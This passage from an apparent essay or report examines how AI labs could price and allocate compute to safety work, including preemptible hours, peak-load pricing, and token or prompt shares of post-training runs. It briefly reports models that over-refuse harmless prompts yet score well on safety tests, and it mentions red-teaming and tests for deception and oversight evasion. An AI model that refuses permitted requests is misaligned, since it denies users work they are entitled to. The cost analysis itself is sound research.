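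Activity-based costing lets a lab use different weights for different costs. Power is the right weight for electricity and cooling. For the chips themselves, the lab could use what it pays for each type, but prices change over time and differ between suppliers. In August 2025, according to Nanos and colleagues, smaller cloud companies rented Nvidia's B200 chips for about $2.40 an hour, while the largest providers charged about $3.10. Using an average price for each type of chip would keep such differences out of the safety share.

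Throughput is the natural weight for a share of computing capacity, but it measures what the chips could do, and a job may do much less. Denain and Wu found that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs. An experiment that spends most of its time waiting for data gains little from a faster chip, so moving it from an H100 to a GB200 could multiply its weighted hours by almost 2.53. The higher figure is a reasonable measure of how much capacity the lab gave up for the experiment, but not of how much computation the experiment performed.

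### Who chooses the drivers?

Critics can object that activity-based costing replaces one arbitrary key with several. The example lab could charge for its network by GPU-hours, since every chip has a network connection whether or not a job uses it, or by peak traffic, on the grounds that only large training runs need such a fast network. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives some support for charging by peak traffic. It estimates that the network between servers makes up 19 percent of the hardware cost of smaller clusters and 20 percent for clusters of 4,096 chips or more, which need a third layer of switches.

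The choice of cost drivers can change safety's charge by more than the correction the method was meant to make. Suppose the lab charges for the network by peak traffic, for storage by data read and written, and for support by GPU-hours. If safety-only jobs account for none of the peak traffic and 8 percent of the data, safety's charge is $9.2 million, less than under the flat rate. If the lab instead charges for the network by GPU-hours and keeps its original drivers for storage and support, the charge is $13.25 million.

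The best reply to Thomas's charge of incorrigibility is that a cost driver can be tested. If terabyte-months cause storage costs, deleting half of the safety team's files should eventually cut the lab's storage bill by about $1.5 million a quarter. If the bill hardly changes, terabyte-months are the wrong driver. Price lists also provide evidence. Nanos and colleagues note that Amazon charges about three times as much for one storage service at four times the speed, so a driver that measures only the quantity of data misses part of the cause. Thomas's charge is therefore much weaker here than for a joint cost.

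Meister reports Cooper and Kaplan's warning that activity-based costing should not be used to project short-run costs. Many costs stay fixed until managers get rid of unused capacity or find another use for it. If a lab used less storage, its storage bill might fall within months, but less network traffic would not reduce the cost of its network until it built or rented its next cluster. When two cost drivers rise and fall together, the lab also cannot tell from past records which one causes the cost.

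Team budgets are unsuitable as a key for allocating the cluster's cost, because doubling the safety team's budget would raise the reported cost of safety compute even if the team ran no additional jobs. Kaplan and Porter (2011), in *How to Solve the Cost Crisis in Health Care*, criticise hospitals and doctors for making the same mistake when they allocate costs by how much insurers reimburse them instead of by the resources they use.

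Biddle and Steinberg's point that managers can use different allocations for different decisions also applies to drivers. *One Cost System Isn't Enough* (Kaplan, 1988) describes a chemical company whose system estimated the full costs of its products well but was no use for controlling costs. A lab could charge its teams for peak traffic to discourage congestion, but use total traffic to report the cost of safety work. Readers of that report would need to know which driver the lab used.

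### Costs that no activity drives

Cooper and Kaplan recognised that some costs do not vary with the amount of work. Management And Accounting Web describes their four levels of activity, which have close equivalents on a cluster:

- Unit-level activities increase with each unit of output, as chip time does with each hour of a job.
- Batch-level activities occur once per batch, like loading a model and its data when a job starts.
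- Product-sustaining activities support a product line whatever its volume, like maintaining the code for a suite of safety tests.
- Facility-sustaining activities keep the whole site running, like guarding the building.

The first three have drivers, or at least an identifiable user. A safety team's work doesn't change the cost of guarding the building, so a lab must either divide that cost by a conventional key, such as GPU-hours, or leave it undivided. An article on costing methods in Strategic Finance calls dividing it "push" costing, because every expense of the period is assigned to some cost object. Such costs are probably small on a large cluster. Buildings and power equipment are a fifth of the yearly cost in the estimates above, but most of that pays for power and cooling capacity, which depends on the kilowatts that jobs need.

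A shared file is a harder case than a guard, because part of its cost does have a driver. Upadhyaya and colleagues describe an arrangement in Amazon's storage service in which people share data and each pays for their own access. A lab could likewise charge its safety team each time the team loads the base model. The cost of storing the model would remain joint.

The same limit applies to the example run, on a much larger scale. Activity-based costing can improve the estimate of the whole run's cost by counting network traffic and hours lost to failures. Dividing that cost between safety and capability would require a driver inside the run, and the obvious candidate is tokens. Suppose 40 percent of the run's tokens come from safety data. If tokens caused the cost, leaving out that data would save 12 million GPU-hours, but the lab would actually save only 3 million. Tokens therefore fail the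 test that a driver such as terabyte-months can pass, and a more detailed log of the run would not change the result.

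## The cost of safety experiments on spare or idle capacity

At a flat rate of $2 per GPU-hour, an experiment with guaranteed chips costs the same per hour as one that runs at night on chips nobody else wants. If 2 million of the example lab's 5 million safety-only hours ran on such leftover chips, those hours could cost as little as $0.12 million or as much as $4 million, depending on how the lab values an hour that would otherwise go unused.

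### How schedulers fill the gaps

Capacity is idle when no job is running on it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute, with idle compute as a separate category. That category includes chips that are out of service, new racks that have not started work, and spare chips held in case others fail. In the paper's example, 7 percent of a company's compute is idle, compared with 15 percent at the example lab. A spare chip could run experiments until the operator needs it, but an unconnected rack could not.

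A preemptible job is one that the scheduler may stop when a higher-priority job needs its chips. Cloud companies sell preemptible hours at a discount, often as "spot instances". The buyer gets 30 to 120 seconds' warning before losing the machine (Sean 2026, *Spot Instances*). Within a company, the scheduler places high-priority jobs first, lets preemptible jobs use the remaining chips, and stops some of them when another high-priority job arrives.

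Google's scheduler, Borg, links these priorities to internal prices. In *Borg: the Next Generation*, Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed records from eight of its clusters for May 2019. Jobs in the free tier, the lowest, incurred no internal charge, and jobs in the batch tier above it incurred a low one. Neither tier guaranteed service. Production jobs were charged full price, and Borg stopped lower-tier jobs to make room for them. Between 2011 and 2019, much of the free-tier work moved to the batch tier, so Google began charging for it. These clusters ran general computing work, so the records show that a company can set a price of zero, but not what an AI developer charges for a GPU.

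*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence from a cluster of 10,365 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba. In October 2024, jobs were using between 63 and 85 percent of the cluster's GPUs, depending on the model of GPU. Yet jobs that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours. One reason is that free GPUs are often scattered across servers, so a job that needs eight on the same server can't use them. A small safety experiment could run on one of those GPUs without delaying anyone, while a larger one would have to join the queue.

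### Four valuations

Charging full average cost means applying the flat rate of $2 an hour, so the 2 million preemptible hours cost $4 million. The lab doesn't have to work out which hours were spare, and an auditor can check the total using the bill and the scheduler's log.

The market spot price is what the lab would pay a cloud company for similar hours. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists preemptible H100 hours from $0.79, compared with $4.50 for an ordinary hour, and Sean reported the same prices on November 29, 2026. At $0.80 an hour, the lab's preemptible hours would cost $1.6 million. But Nebius' listed spot price is a starting price that can change every 15 minutes, and the lab would need about 900 chips running all quarter. A price comparison by Spheron, a GPU rental company, listed CoreWeave's spot price as about $2.46 in October 2026. At that rate, the same hours would cost $4.92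 million, more than at the lab's own average cost.

The word "spot" can also mislead. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index of GPU rents across the whole cloud market, so the index does not measure the price of interruptible hours.

The third valuation counts only the extra electricity. An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, which costs roughly $0.06 an hour at the electricity price in Epoch AI's model, or $0.12 million for 2 million hours. Cooling and the rest of the server add to this. The newsletter Augment Pulse reports that the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis has more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, or nearly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, the electricity would cost about $0.23 million. An idle server also uses some power, so the extra cost is smaller than this.

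Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the hour. Gan prices safety compute by the services that customers lose when a developer moves compute to safety research. But a preemptible experiment runs only when no customer job needs the chips, so it displaces only the next job in the low-priority queue, if there is one. Suppose another experiment, worth $1 an hour to the lab, was waiting during half of the 2 million hours. The opportunity cost is then $1 million for those hours and $60,000 in electricity for the rest.

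| Valuation | Price per hour | Preemptible hours | All safety-only work | Share of $200m bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full average cost | $2.00 | $4.00m | $10.00m | 5.0% |
| Market spot price | $0.80 | $1.60m | $7.60m | 3.8% |
| Opportunity cost | $0.53 | $1.06m | $7.06m | 3.5% |
| Extra electricity | $0.06 | $0.12m | $6.12m | 3.1% |

The table values the other 3 million safety-only hours at $2 throughout. A lab that applied opportunity cost to these hours as well as the cheap ones might have to charge more for them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. If the lab could have rented out its guaranteed hours at that price, using them for safety cost it $8.2 million, and the table's $6 million understates what it gave up.

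Two of the valuations correspond to the limits on a fair charge. The lower limit is the cost of electricity, which is the experiments' incremental cost if the lab would have had the same cluster without them. The upper limit is their stand-alone cost, which is close to the spot price because the safety team could have run them on rented chips. A charge of $2 exceeds the upper limit if the team could have rented enough chips at $0.80, but not if it would have had to pay CoreWeave's $2.46. Both comparisons assume that the lab would let an unreleased model run on another company's machines.

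### Do quiet hours owe anything for the chips?

If the safety team pays only $1.6 million for hours that cost $4 million on average, other users must cover the remaining $2.4 million. Economists who studied electricity prices had a reason to think this could be right. A power company needs enough capacity for its busiest hours, so supplying more electricity then requires more power stations, while supplying more at night requires only fuel. The French economist Marcel Boiteux worked out the consequences for prices in 1949, and Steiner's *Peak Loads and Efficient Pricing* (1957) solved a two-period version of the problem. *Peak Load Pricing*, from the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, applies the same reasoning to a telephone network, where demand in business hours causes the cost of capacity and an extra call at other times costs almost nothing.

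Suppose each chip has one busy hour for every quiet hour. Let b be the running cost of an hour and K the cost of owning the chip for both hours. The prices are:

Quiet hour = b

Busy hour = b + K

If running costs are $0.06 per hour and the average total cost is $2 per hour, K is 2 × ($2 − $0.06) = $3.88. A quiet hour then costs $0.06 and a busy hour costs $0.06 + $3.88 = $3.94, which together cover the $4 cost of the two hours. The safety team would pay $0.12 million for its preemptible hours if they were all quiet.

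This works only if demand stays below capacity in the quiet hours. At $0.06 an hour, researchers might submit so many jobs that the cluster fills up at night too. The lab would then have to raise the quiet price, perhaps to $1.20, and lower the busy price, perhaps to $2.80, until demand in each period matched capacity. The textbook chapter *15.7 Peak-load Pricing* states that, in general, either peak users pay the whole cost of capacity or the prices even out demand so that no peak remains. In the second case, costs determine only the sum of the two prices. The split depends on what each group of users would pay, just as demand set the prices of Mill's coke and gas. Paul Joskow's *Contributions to the theory of marginal cost pricing* notes that American economists stressed this second case, while the British approach seemed to ignore it.

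The lab may have chosen the size of its cluster partly with overnight safety experiments in mind. If it would have ordered fewer chips without them, those experiments caused some of the capacity cost. They might also have affected how long the lab committed to paying for chips. A lab that needed chips only at busy times could rent them for short periods, but one with useful work for every hour has more reason to sign a long lease.

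John Wenders similarly argued in *Peak load pricing in the electric utility industry* that off-peak electricity prices should almost always include some capacity cost, because power companies use different kinds of plant for demands of different lengths. Panzar argued in *Neoclassical approach to peak-load pricing* that the traditional result came from its assumptions about technology, and that under other standard assumptions users in all periods should contribute to capacity costs. But *Peak Load Pricing* (1979), a working paper by Robert Hahn, changed a different assumption and found that off-peak users should rarely pay for capacity. The theory therefore doesn't settle for every cluster whether off-peak users should pay for capacity. A lab could check its purchasing plans, which might show whether overnight research helped justify an order.

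*Heterogeneous users and the peak-load-pricing model* concludes that when groups need different things from a shared facility, they should pay capacity charges specific to those needs, regardless of when they use the facility. A safety team that needed extra storage would therefore owe the cost of that storage even if all its jobs ran at night.

*A contribution to peak load pricing* describes another objection, that it is unfair for off-peak users to pay nothing for capacity that peak users have bought. The objection is weaker as a claim that the safety team is subsidized, because under Faulhaber's test the team receives no subsidy as long as it covers its incremental cost.

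AI developers may not have any quiet hours. Anthropic's demand for compute has usually exceeded its capacity, and its filing calls the compute market "intensely competitive", as Forlini reports. Rental prices also suggest scarcity. Nebius raised its ordinary H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 in October 2026, according to Spheron. For the newer B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rent of $9.52 an hour in late November, about four times what smaller cloud companies charged in August 2025. If jobs are always waiting, every hour is a peak hour and every user owes part of the capacity cost.

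Even when chips are scarce overall, not every leftover hour is worth much, as the scattered free chips at Alibaba show. The scheduler's log is better evidence of an hour's value than market prices, because a lab can use it to check whether a waiting job could have used the same chips. A lab should be wary of choosing a few busy hours as its "peak". Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Making Sense of Peak Load Cost Allocations* lists at least half a dozen measures that utilities use, including a customer group's contribution to a single peak and its contribution to several peaks. If no safety jobs were running at the busiest moment of the quarter, a lab using the single-peak measure would charge them nothing for capacity.

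### Lost work and waiting

Researchers get less out of a preemptible hour than a guaranteed one because their jobs can be evicted. At Alibaba, Duan and colleagues found that preemptible jobs had an average eviction rate of about 49.5 percent. The rate peaked at 93.5 percent in the late morning and fell to 2.3 percent at quiet times, when a preemptible hour was nearly as dependable as a guaranteed one. Their scheduler, which forecasts demand and stops the jobs that lose the least when interrupted, reduced evictions by a third and waiting times by 44 percent. The value of a preemptible hour therefore depends partly on the scheduling software.

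Suppose interruptions come at random, once every five hours on average. If a job saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 10 minutes to restart, an average interruption wastes 40 minutes, or 13 percent of the chip time. The safety team's 2 million hours then yield about 1.73 million useful hours, each of which costs $0.92 at the $0.80 spot price.

A job that saves no checkpoints has to start again after every interruption. If it needs L hours of work and interruptions come every m hours on average, the expected chip time is:

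Expected hours = m × (e^(L/m) − 1)

With m = 5, a 10-hour job takes about 32 hours on average, even if restarting takes no time. At the spot price, each useful hour then costs $2.56, which is more than the lab's average cost for a guaranteed hour. A job that can save its progress during the warning period avoids most of this loss.

GPU-hours don't include the time researchers spend waiting for capacity. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a few hours in the queue can delay a researcher by a working day. A safety test is also worth much less if it finishes after the model's release. Charging preemptible hours at the full average cost therefore overstates how much they help safety work. A lab that turns down its safety team's requests for chips, as press reports said OpenAI did, could still report a large number of preemptible hours, so it should list them separately from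 guaranteed hours.

Giving small experiments a higher priority might take very little compute from other teams. Tirmazi and colleagues found that the largest 1 percent of jobs on Google's clusters used more than 99 percent of the computing resources. They argued that the other jobs could run with little or no queueing if the scheduler isolated them from the largest ones. If a few large jobs also use most of the compute on an AI cluster, a lab could remove most of the wait for small safety experiments without taking many chips from its large training runs.

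### Who pays for hours that nobody uses?

The example lab's remaining 15 million idle hours cost $30 million. The lab can report this as a separate item, as Cooper and Kaplan recommended for unused capacity, and leave the charge for safety-only work at $10 million. Or it can spread the whole bill over the 85 million hours that jobs used. This raises the rate to $2.35 an hour, the cost of safety-only work to $11.8 million, and its share of the bill from 5 to 5.9 percent.

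A third treatment, based on peak-load theory, is to charge the cost of idle time to the jobs that required such a large cluster. At the example lab, that is most likely the 30-million-hour post-training run. But that run served both safety and capability, so the lab would have to divide the idle cost by the same disputed rule as the cost of the run itself.

When a lab rents chips by the hour, the cloud company bears the cost of unbooked hours, but a lab with a long contract takes on that risk itself. Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would reduce its margins. It would also leave the company with spare chips.

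A lab in that position could raise its safety share at almost no expense. If the example lab gave 10 million of its idle hours to safety researchers, safety-only work would rise from 5 to 15 percent of its GPU-hours, and from $10 million to $30 million at full average cost. The lab would spend only about $0.6 million more, for electricity. The researchers would have three times as much compute, at least until demand recovered and the scheduler began stopping their jobs.

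## Post-training runs that teach helpfulness and harmlessness together

A lab has to decide how many of the example run's 30 million GPU-hours count as safety work, whatever price it puts on each hour. It can base the split on its training records by counting the tokens in its safety data, the prompts, or the criteria it uses to reward answers. It can also assign the whole run to its main purpose. These allocation keys are easy to apply and don't require estimating the cost of a run that never happened, but safety's share of the same run can range from zero to 30 million hours depending on the key.

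### Helpful-only and combined models

Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together goes back to early work at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers, trained a preference model to predict their choices, and used its predictions to reward a language model.

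*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, describes how the company collected the comparisons. Workers saw a prompt and two answers, and chose the more helpful answer in some tasks and the more harmless one in others. For the harmlessness tasks, they also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both kinds of data. The models trained on both were significantly more harmless. Training a helpful-only model is an example of the capability-only run that a lab needs to measure the incremental cost of safety.

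### Where safety enters each stage

A post-training run now usually has three stages. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Each example pairs a prompt, such as a maths problem, with an answer written by a person or another model, and training makes the tokens of that answer more likely. Some examples teach safety by showing how to respond to dangerous requests.

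*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made examples that teach helpfulness and harmlessness together for GPT-5. Researchers added the relevant safety policy to each prompt and had a reasoning model answer it. A judge model filtered out unsafe answers. The researchers then trained on the remaining answers, the recorded reasoning and the original prompts without the policy. Generating and judging these examples uses compute that the token count of the finished data set does not include.

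In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Both the prompts and the labels are used to teach safety. If a prompt asks for help with a weapon, for example, the answer that declines is labelled better.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and software scores them. A program can check a maths result or run code against tests, and a judge model can grade open-ended answers, sometimes against a list of criteria called a rubric. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a version of this stage used for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model answers each prompt eight times, and the software compares each answer's reward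 with the average for the group:

Advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the eight answers

If three of eight answers pass a test and earn a reward of 1 while the other five earn 0, the average reward is 0.375. The passing answers have an advantage of 0.625 and become more likely, while the others have an advantage of −0.375 and become less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the software discards the group, and the compute used to generate them has no effect on the weights.

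Safety enters this stage through the reward. For safety-related prompts, OpenAI gives each answer a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets almost none. The model can still get a good reward for declining if it explains why and offers a constructive alternative.

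Multiplying the scores makes it impossible to say how much of the reward came from each. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.4. Raising safety by 0.1 would add 0.08 to the reward, while raising helpfulness by 0.1 would add only 0.05. The value of improving either score depends on the other, so this is a clear case of the interaction that Thomas thought made separate contributions meaningless.

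### The safety fraction of an open recipe

The Allen Institute publishes its post-training data and reports much of the compute it uses, so outsiders can calculate a safety fraction for its models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the forerunner of the Olmo 3 recipe. Of the 939,344 prompts in its supervised stage, 110,983 (11.8 percent) were in a category called safety and non-compliance. The same category made up 15.0 percent of the preference-tuning prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

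Even this count depends on how prompts are classified. About 11,000 of the supervised prompts come from a data set on non-compliance, which covers incomplete or unanswerable requests as well as unsafe ones. Leaving that data set out lowers the share to 10.6 percent.

The supervised stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, a later model for everyday chat, used 110,295 safety prompts, almost the same number as Tulu 3. But the total number of prompts had grown to 2.15 million, so the safety share fell to 5.1 percent. In the example run, the Tulu 3 share assigns 3.5 million GPU-hours to safety work and the Olmo 3 share assigns 1.5 million. A lab that used the prompt key would report a smaller safety share whenever it added maths or coding data, even if it kept all its safety data.

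Safety prompts made up a still lower share, 3.8 percent, of the supervised data for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. That data set repeats many prompts, including in about 753,000 maths examples where each problem appears up to 16 times with different answers. Counting each of those problems once would raise the safety share to about 5.6 percent.

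Ettinger and colleagues report 45.2 billion tokens for this stage, but they do not divide the total between safety and other data. The two shares are related as follows:

Token share = prompt share × (average length of a safety example ÷ average length of all examples)

Safety examples could well be shorter than average, because the reasoning for a hard maths problem can run to 32,000 tokens. If they were a third as long as the average, the 3.8 percent of prompts that concern safety would contain about 1.3 percent of the tokens. The institute has released the data, so anyone could count the tokens.

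The published training times also allow a rough estimate based on GPU-hours. The table allocates each stage's hours according to the share of its prompts that concern safety. It assumes that the preference stage had four runs, as the supervised stage did, and excludes evaluations.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Think (32 billion weights) | GPU-hours | Safety share of prompts | Hours assigned to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
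| Supervised fine-tuning | 36,900 | 3.8% | 1,410 |
| Preference tuning | 4,600 | 5.9% | 270 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 26,900 | 0% | 0 |
| Further reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 112,900 | 0% | 0 |

Safety's share is about 2.5 percent for the first release and falls to 0.9 percent after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. In the example run, 0.9 percent would be less than 0.3 million GPU-hours.

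The zeros are approximate. Ettinger and colleagues list no safety category for reinforcement learning, but about 7,100 of the 104,869 prompts came from the supervised data for Tulu 3. If those prompts were typical of the Tulu 3 data, about 840 of them concerned safety, or 0.8 percent of all the prompts.

Splitting the hours within a stage by the number of prompts is also inaccurate, especially in reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight model, generating answers took about five times as much compute as updating the weights. The answers averaged about 14,600 tokens, so a refusal of 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning before it, would take roughly 7 percent as much compute to generate as an average answer.

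GPU-hours also leave out work that a lab buys from other companies. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers for Tulu 3's preference data cost about $10,000. The supervised stage for the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights took 192 GPU-hours, which would cost $384 at the example lab's price. If a lab used its own model to rate the answers, that work would run on its own cluster as inference.

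### Four keys for the example run

Suppose safety data makes up 4 percent of the example run's tokens and 12 percent of its prompts, which makes safety examples a third as long as the average. These figures are closer to the open recipes than the 40 percent token share used above to test tokens as a cost driver. Suppose also that the lab rewards answers on two criteria, helpfulness and safety.

| Key | Safety's fraction | GPU-hours | Cost | Within the limits of 3–12 million? |
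|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4% | 1.2 million | $2.4 million | No, too low |
| Prompts | 12% | 3.6 million | $7.2 million | Yes |
| Reward criteria | One of two | 15 million | $30 million | No, too high |
| Main purpose: capability | None | 0 | $0 | No, too low |
| Main purpose: safety | All | 30 million | $60 million | No, too high |

The token key falls 1.8 million hours short of the lower limit. This can happen when a token of safety data needs more compute than an average token. The lab may have to generate and judge the examples, run extra reinforcement learning with a safety judge, and train for longer to recover any skills that the safety data weakened.

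The prompt key gives a result barely within the limits. It would also give a result below the lower limit if the prompt share were under 10 percent, as it is in the supervised data for both Olmo 3 models. The number of prompts is a poor measure of compute, because a prompt can lead to one short answer or eight long ones. A lab could also change its figure by splitting a long conversation into several prompts.

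The reward key gives the same result as an equal split, which is above the upper limit, but only because the lab's rubric counts helpfulness as a single criterion. If the lab replaced helpfulness with accuracy, completeness and clarity, safety would be one of four criteria, and its share would fall to 7.5 million hours. This equals the Shapley value for the run only by coincidence.

Applying the reward key to the whole run also misrepresents how such rewards work. OpenAI multiplies helpfulness and safety scores for safety-related prompts, while a maths problem needs only a check of its answer. If the lab applied its two criteria only to the 12 percent of prompts that concern safety, and allocated hours in proportion to the number of prompts, safety's share would be half of 3.6 million hours, or 1.8 million. The reward key can therefore produce a share outside either limit, depending on which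 prompts it covers.

The main-purpose key assigns the whole run to one purpose. Based on the cost data, that purpose would be capability, whose incremental cost is six times that of safety. The key is reasonable for sorting hundreds of small experiments, where the errors may partly cancel out. It is unsuitable for a single run that takes 30 percent of the lab's compute, because a small change of opinion about the run's purpose would move $60 million between safety and capability.

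### Why one run produces both

Training a model to refuse well is difficult without also training it to understand requests. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model refused the more suspiciously worded one and answered the neutral one in full. Refusal training had trained it to detect signs of bad intent, but the danger came from the details in the answer. GPT-5, trained to judge the safety of its own answer, declined to give the details and suggested safer help. To do that, a model has to identify which details would be dangerous, which depends partly on its capability.

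A model that refuses too much can also score well on safety tests. Ettinger and colleagues tested K2-V2, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It handled 99.6 percent of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 5.7 percent of harmless prompts written in a similar style. Its overall safety score of 88.5 was still the highest in the comparison. To prevent this, developers include harmless requests that look dangerous in their safety data. Tulu 3's developers found that these contrasting examples helped stop their models from refusing safe prompts, so some of the safety data was there to make the models more helpful.

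Preference training likewise made models more useful as products. Bai and colleagues found that their training improved performance on almost all their language tests and was compatible with training for specialised skills such as coding. In Tulu 3, preference tuning raised the smaller model's overall average from 60.6 to 64.7, but its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2, even though 15 percent of the preference prompts concerned safety. The score might have fallen further without those prompts, but their number does not measure how much safer a stage makes the model.

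Olmo 3 Think's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 during the additional reinforcement learning for version 3.1, even though that stage had no safety category. Part of this gain may come from greater caution in general. On one benchmark, the model handled 71.7 percent of harmful prompts successfully, up from 25.6 percent, but it answered only 92.3 percent of harmless ones, down from 99.7 percent. Dividing hours in proportion to prompts assigns none of this stage to safety, although it coincided with the largest safety gain of post-training.

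Yuan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that held the amount of safety training constant. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with rewards for correct refusals and the other with the combined reward for helpfulness and safety. They then tested both on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts, with four answers to each. The version with the combined reward was more helpful and was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests. An allocation key based on the amount of safety training would assign both versions the same safety compute, although one was better at both goals.

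### What safety data does to other skills

The incremental cost of safety includes any extra training needed to restore skills that safety data has weakened. If the data improves those skills instead, the incremental cost could be less than the cost of the hours spent training on it.

In recent experiments, adding safety data raised average scores on other benchmarks in some cases and lowered them in others. Each row below compares versions of a model trained with and without safety data. The averages exclude safety tests, and they are comparable only within a row because the rows cover different sets of benchmarks.

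| Experiment | Average without safety data | Average with safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised stage | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, supervised stage | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised stage | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference stage | 51.0 | 54.3 |

In the Tulu 3 experiment, researchers removed the safety data from the full training mix for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but most of its other scores barely changed. The researchers therefore called safety "orthogonal" to the other skills, meaning that it could vary independently of them.

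For the supervised stages of Olmo 3, the researchers started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added data from one category at a time. Adding safety data to the reasoning mix raised the average score by 1.7 points, the smallest gain of any addition tested. Some of that gain may have come from training on more examples. In the chat mix, safety data lowered the average by 2 points, and more than half of the drop came from one coding test, where the score fell from 23.2 to 14.0.

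The preference experiment seems to favour safety data most strongly, but its result also depends heavily on the coding score. Removing the safety prompts lowered that score from 68.5 to 51.0. Including more coding prompts lowered it almost as much, to 51.7, so the first drop is hard to attribute to anything specific about safety. Ettinger and colleagues warn that the skills that improve do not necessarily match the subject of the prompts.

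Chance also affects these results. In the supervised stage of Tulu 3, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training data, moved the average score by up to 0.3 points for the 8-billion-weight model and 2.6 points for the 70-billion-weight model. The experiments are too small and inconsistent to support a general rule about whether safety data helps or hurts. A lab would have to measure the effect in its own recipe, preferably with several runs of each version.

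### Does this training count as safety work?

Every key in the table except the main-purpose key assumes that training a model to be harmless counts as safety work. The clearest evidence for this view is the Tulu 3 experiment, in which removing the safety data made the model much less safe but left its other abilities almost the same, so it would be odd to call that data capability work. The people who collected the data also meant it to prevent harm, and that is still its purpose even though customers may want a harmless product.

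One argument against counting this training as safety work is that developers need it to make a product at all. The argument is convincing for much of preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues note that earlier work treated preference tuning mainly as a way to align models with human values, whereas they use it to improve reasoning. They pair answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, and train Olmo 3 to prefer the strong model's. In one test, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it to imitate the strong model's answers lowered the score to 64.5. A lab that counted all preference tuning as alignment, and all alignment as safety, would report work on maths and coding as safety work.

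Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a powerful AI system that is aligned, in the narrow sense that it tries to do what its designers or users want, would also be a better tool for people with bad aims. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument is mainly about future systems that surpass people at almost every intellectual task, though they think a milder form of the trade-off might exist today. It applies more to training a model to follow instructions than to training it to refuse harmful requests, which is meant to prevent misuse. The two kinds of training could therefore have opposite effects on the risk of misuse, even within one run.

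*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds this concern into a formal model of funding for alignment research, in which a fraction ρ of the funded work advances capability and the remaining 1 − ρ improves safety. Kapelko takes ρ from the correlation between the funded work and models' general performance across many benchmarks. If ρ were 0.4, only 1.8 million of the 3 million hours that safety added to the example run would count as safety work. But a correlation doesn't measure a share of cost. Better models might score higher on safety tests because they understand the tests better, even if the safety work contributed nothing to their general ability.

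A lab can settle part of the dispute by classifying the data and rewards instead of the training method. Examples of refusing dangerous requests would then count as safety data at any stage, and pairs of good and bad maths solutions would count as capability data even in a stage the lab calls alignment. In the preference stage of Olmo 3 Think, about 94 percent of the prompts would count as capability data. Some examples are harder to classify, such as harmless questions that look dangerous, because they teach the model both when to help and when to refuse.

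## Evaluation and red-teaming before release: safety cost or product cost

The example lab cannot classify its 10 million GPU-hours of evaluations by training data, because evaluations don't change a model's weights. It has to decide whether testing a model before release is safety work or an ordinary cost of making a product. It could count none of those hours as safety work, only the 4 million used for dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming, or all 10 million.

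### What developers test

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1. The two models have the same weights, but Fable blocks risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Most of the tests belong to one of four groups:

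- General benchmarks measure how well the model writes code, solves scientific problems and does office work.
- Dangerous-capability tests cover weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research.
- Red-teaming and refusal tests include single harmful requests and longer conversations.
- An alignment assessment looks for deception, evasion of oversight and other unwanted behaviour.

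Anthropic also assessed the model's own welfare, which is hard to assign to either safety or capability work.

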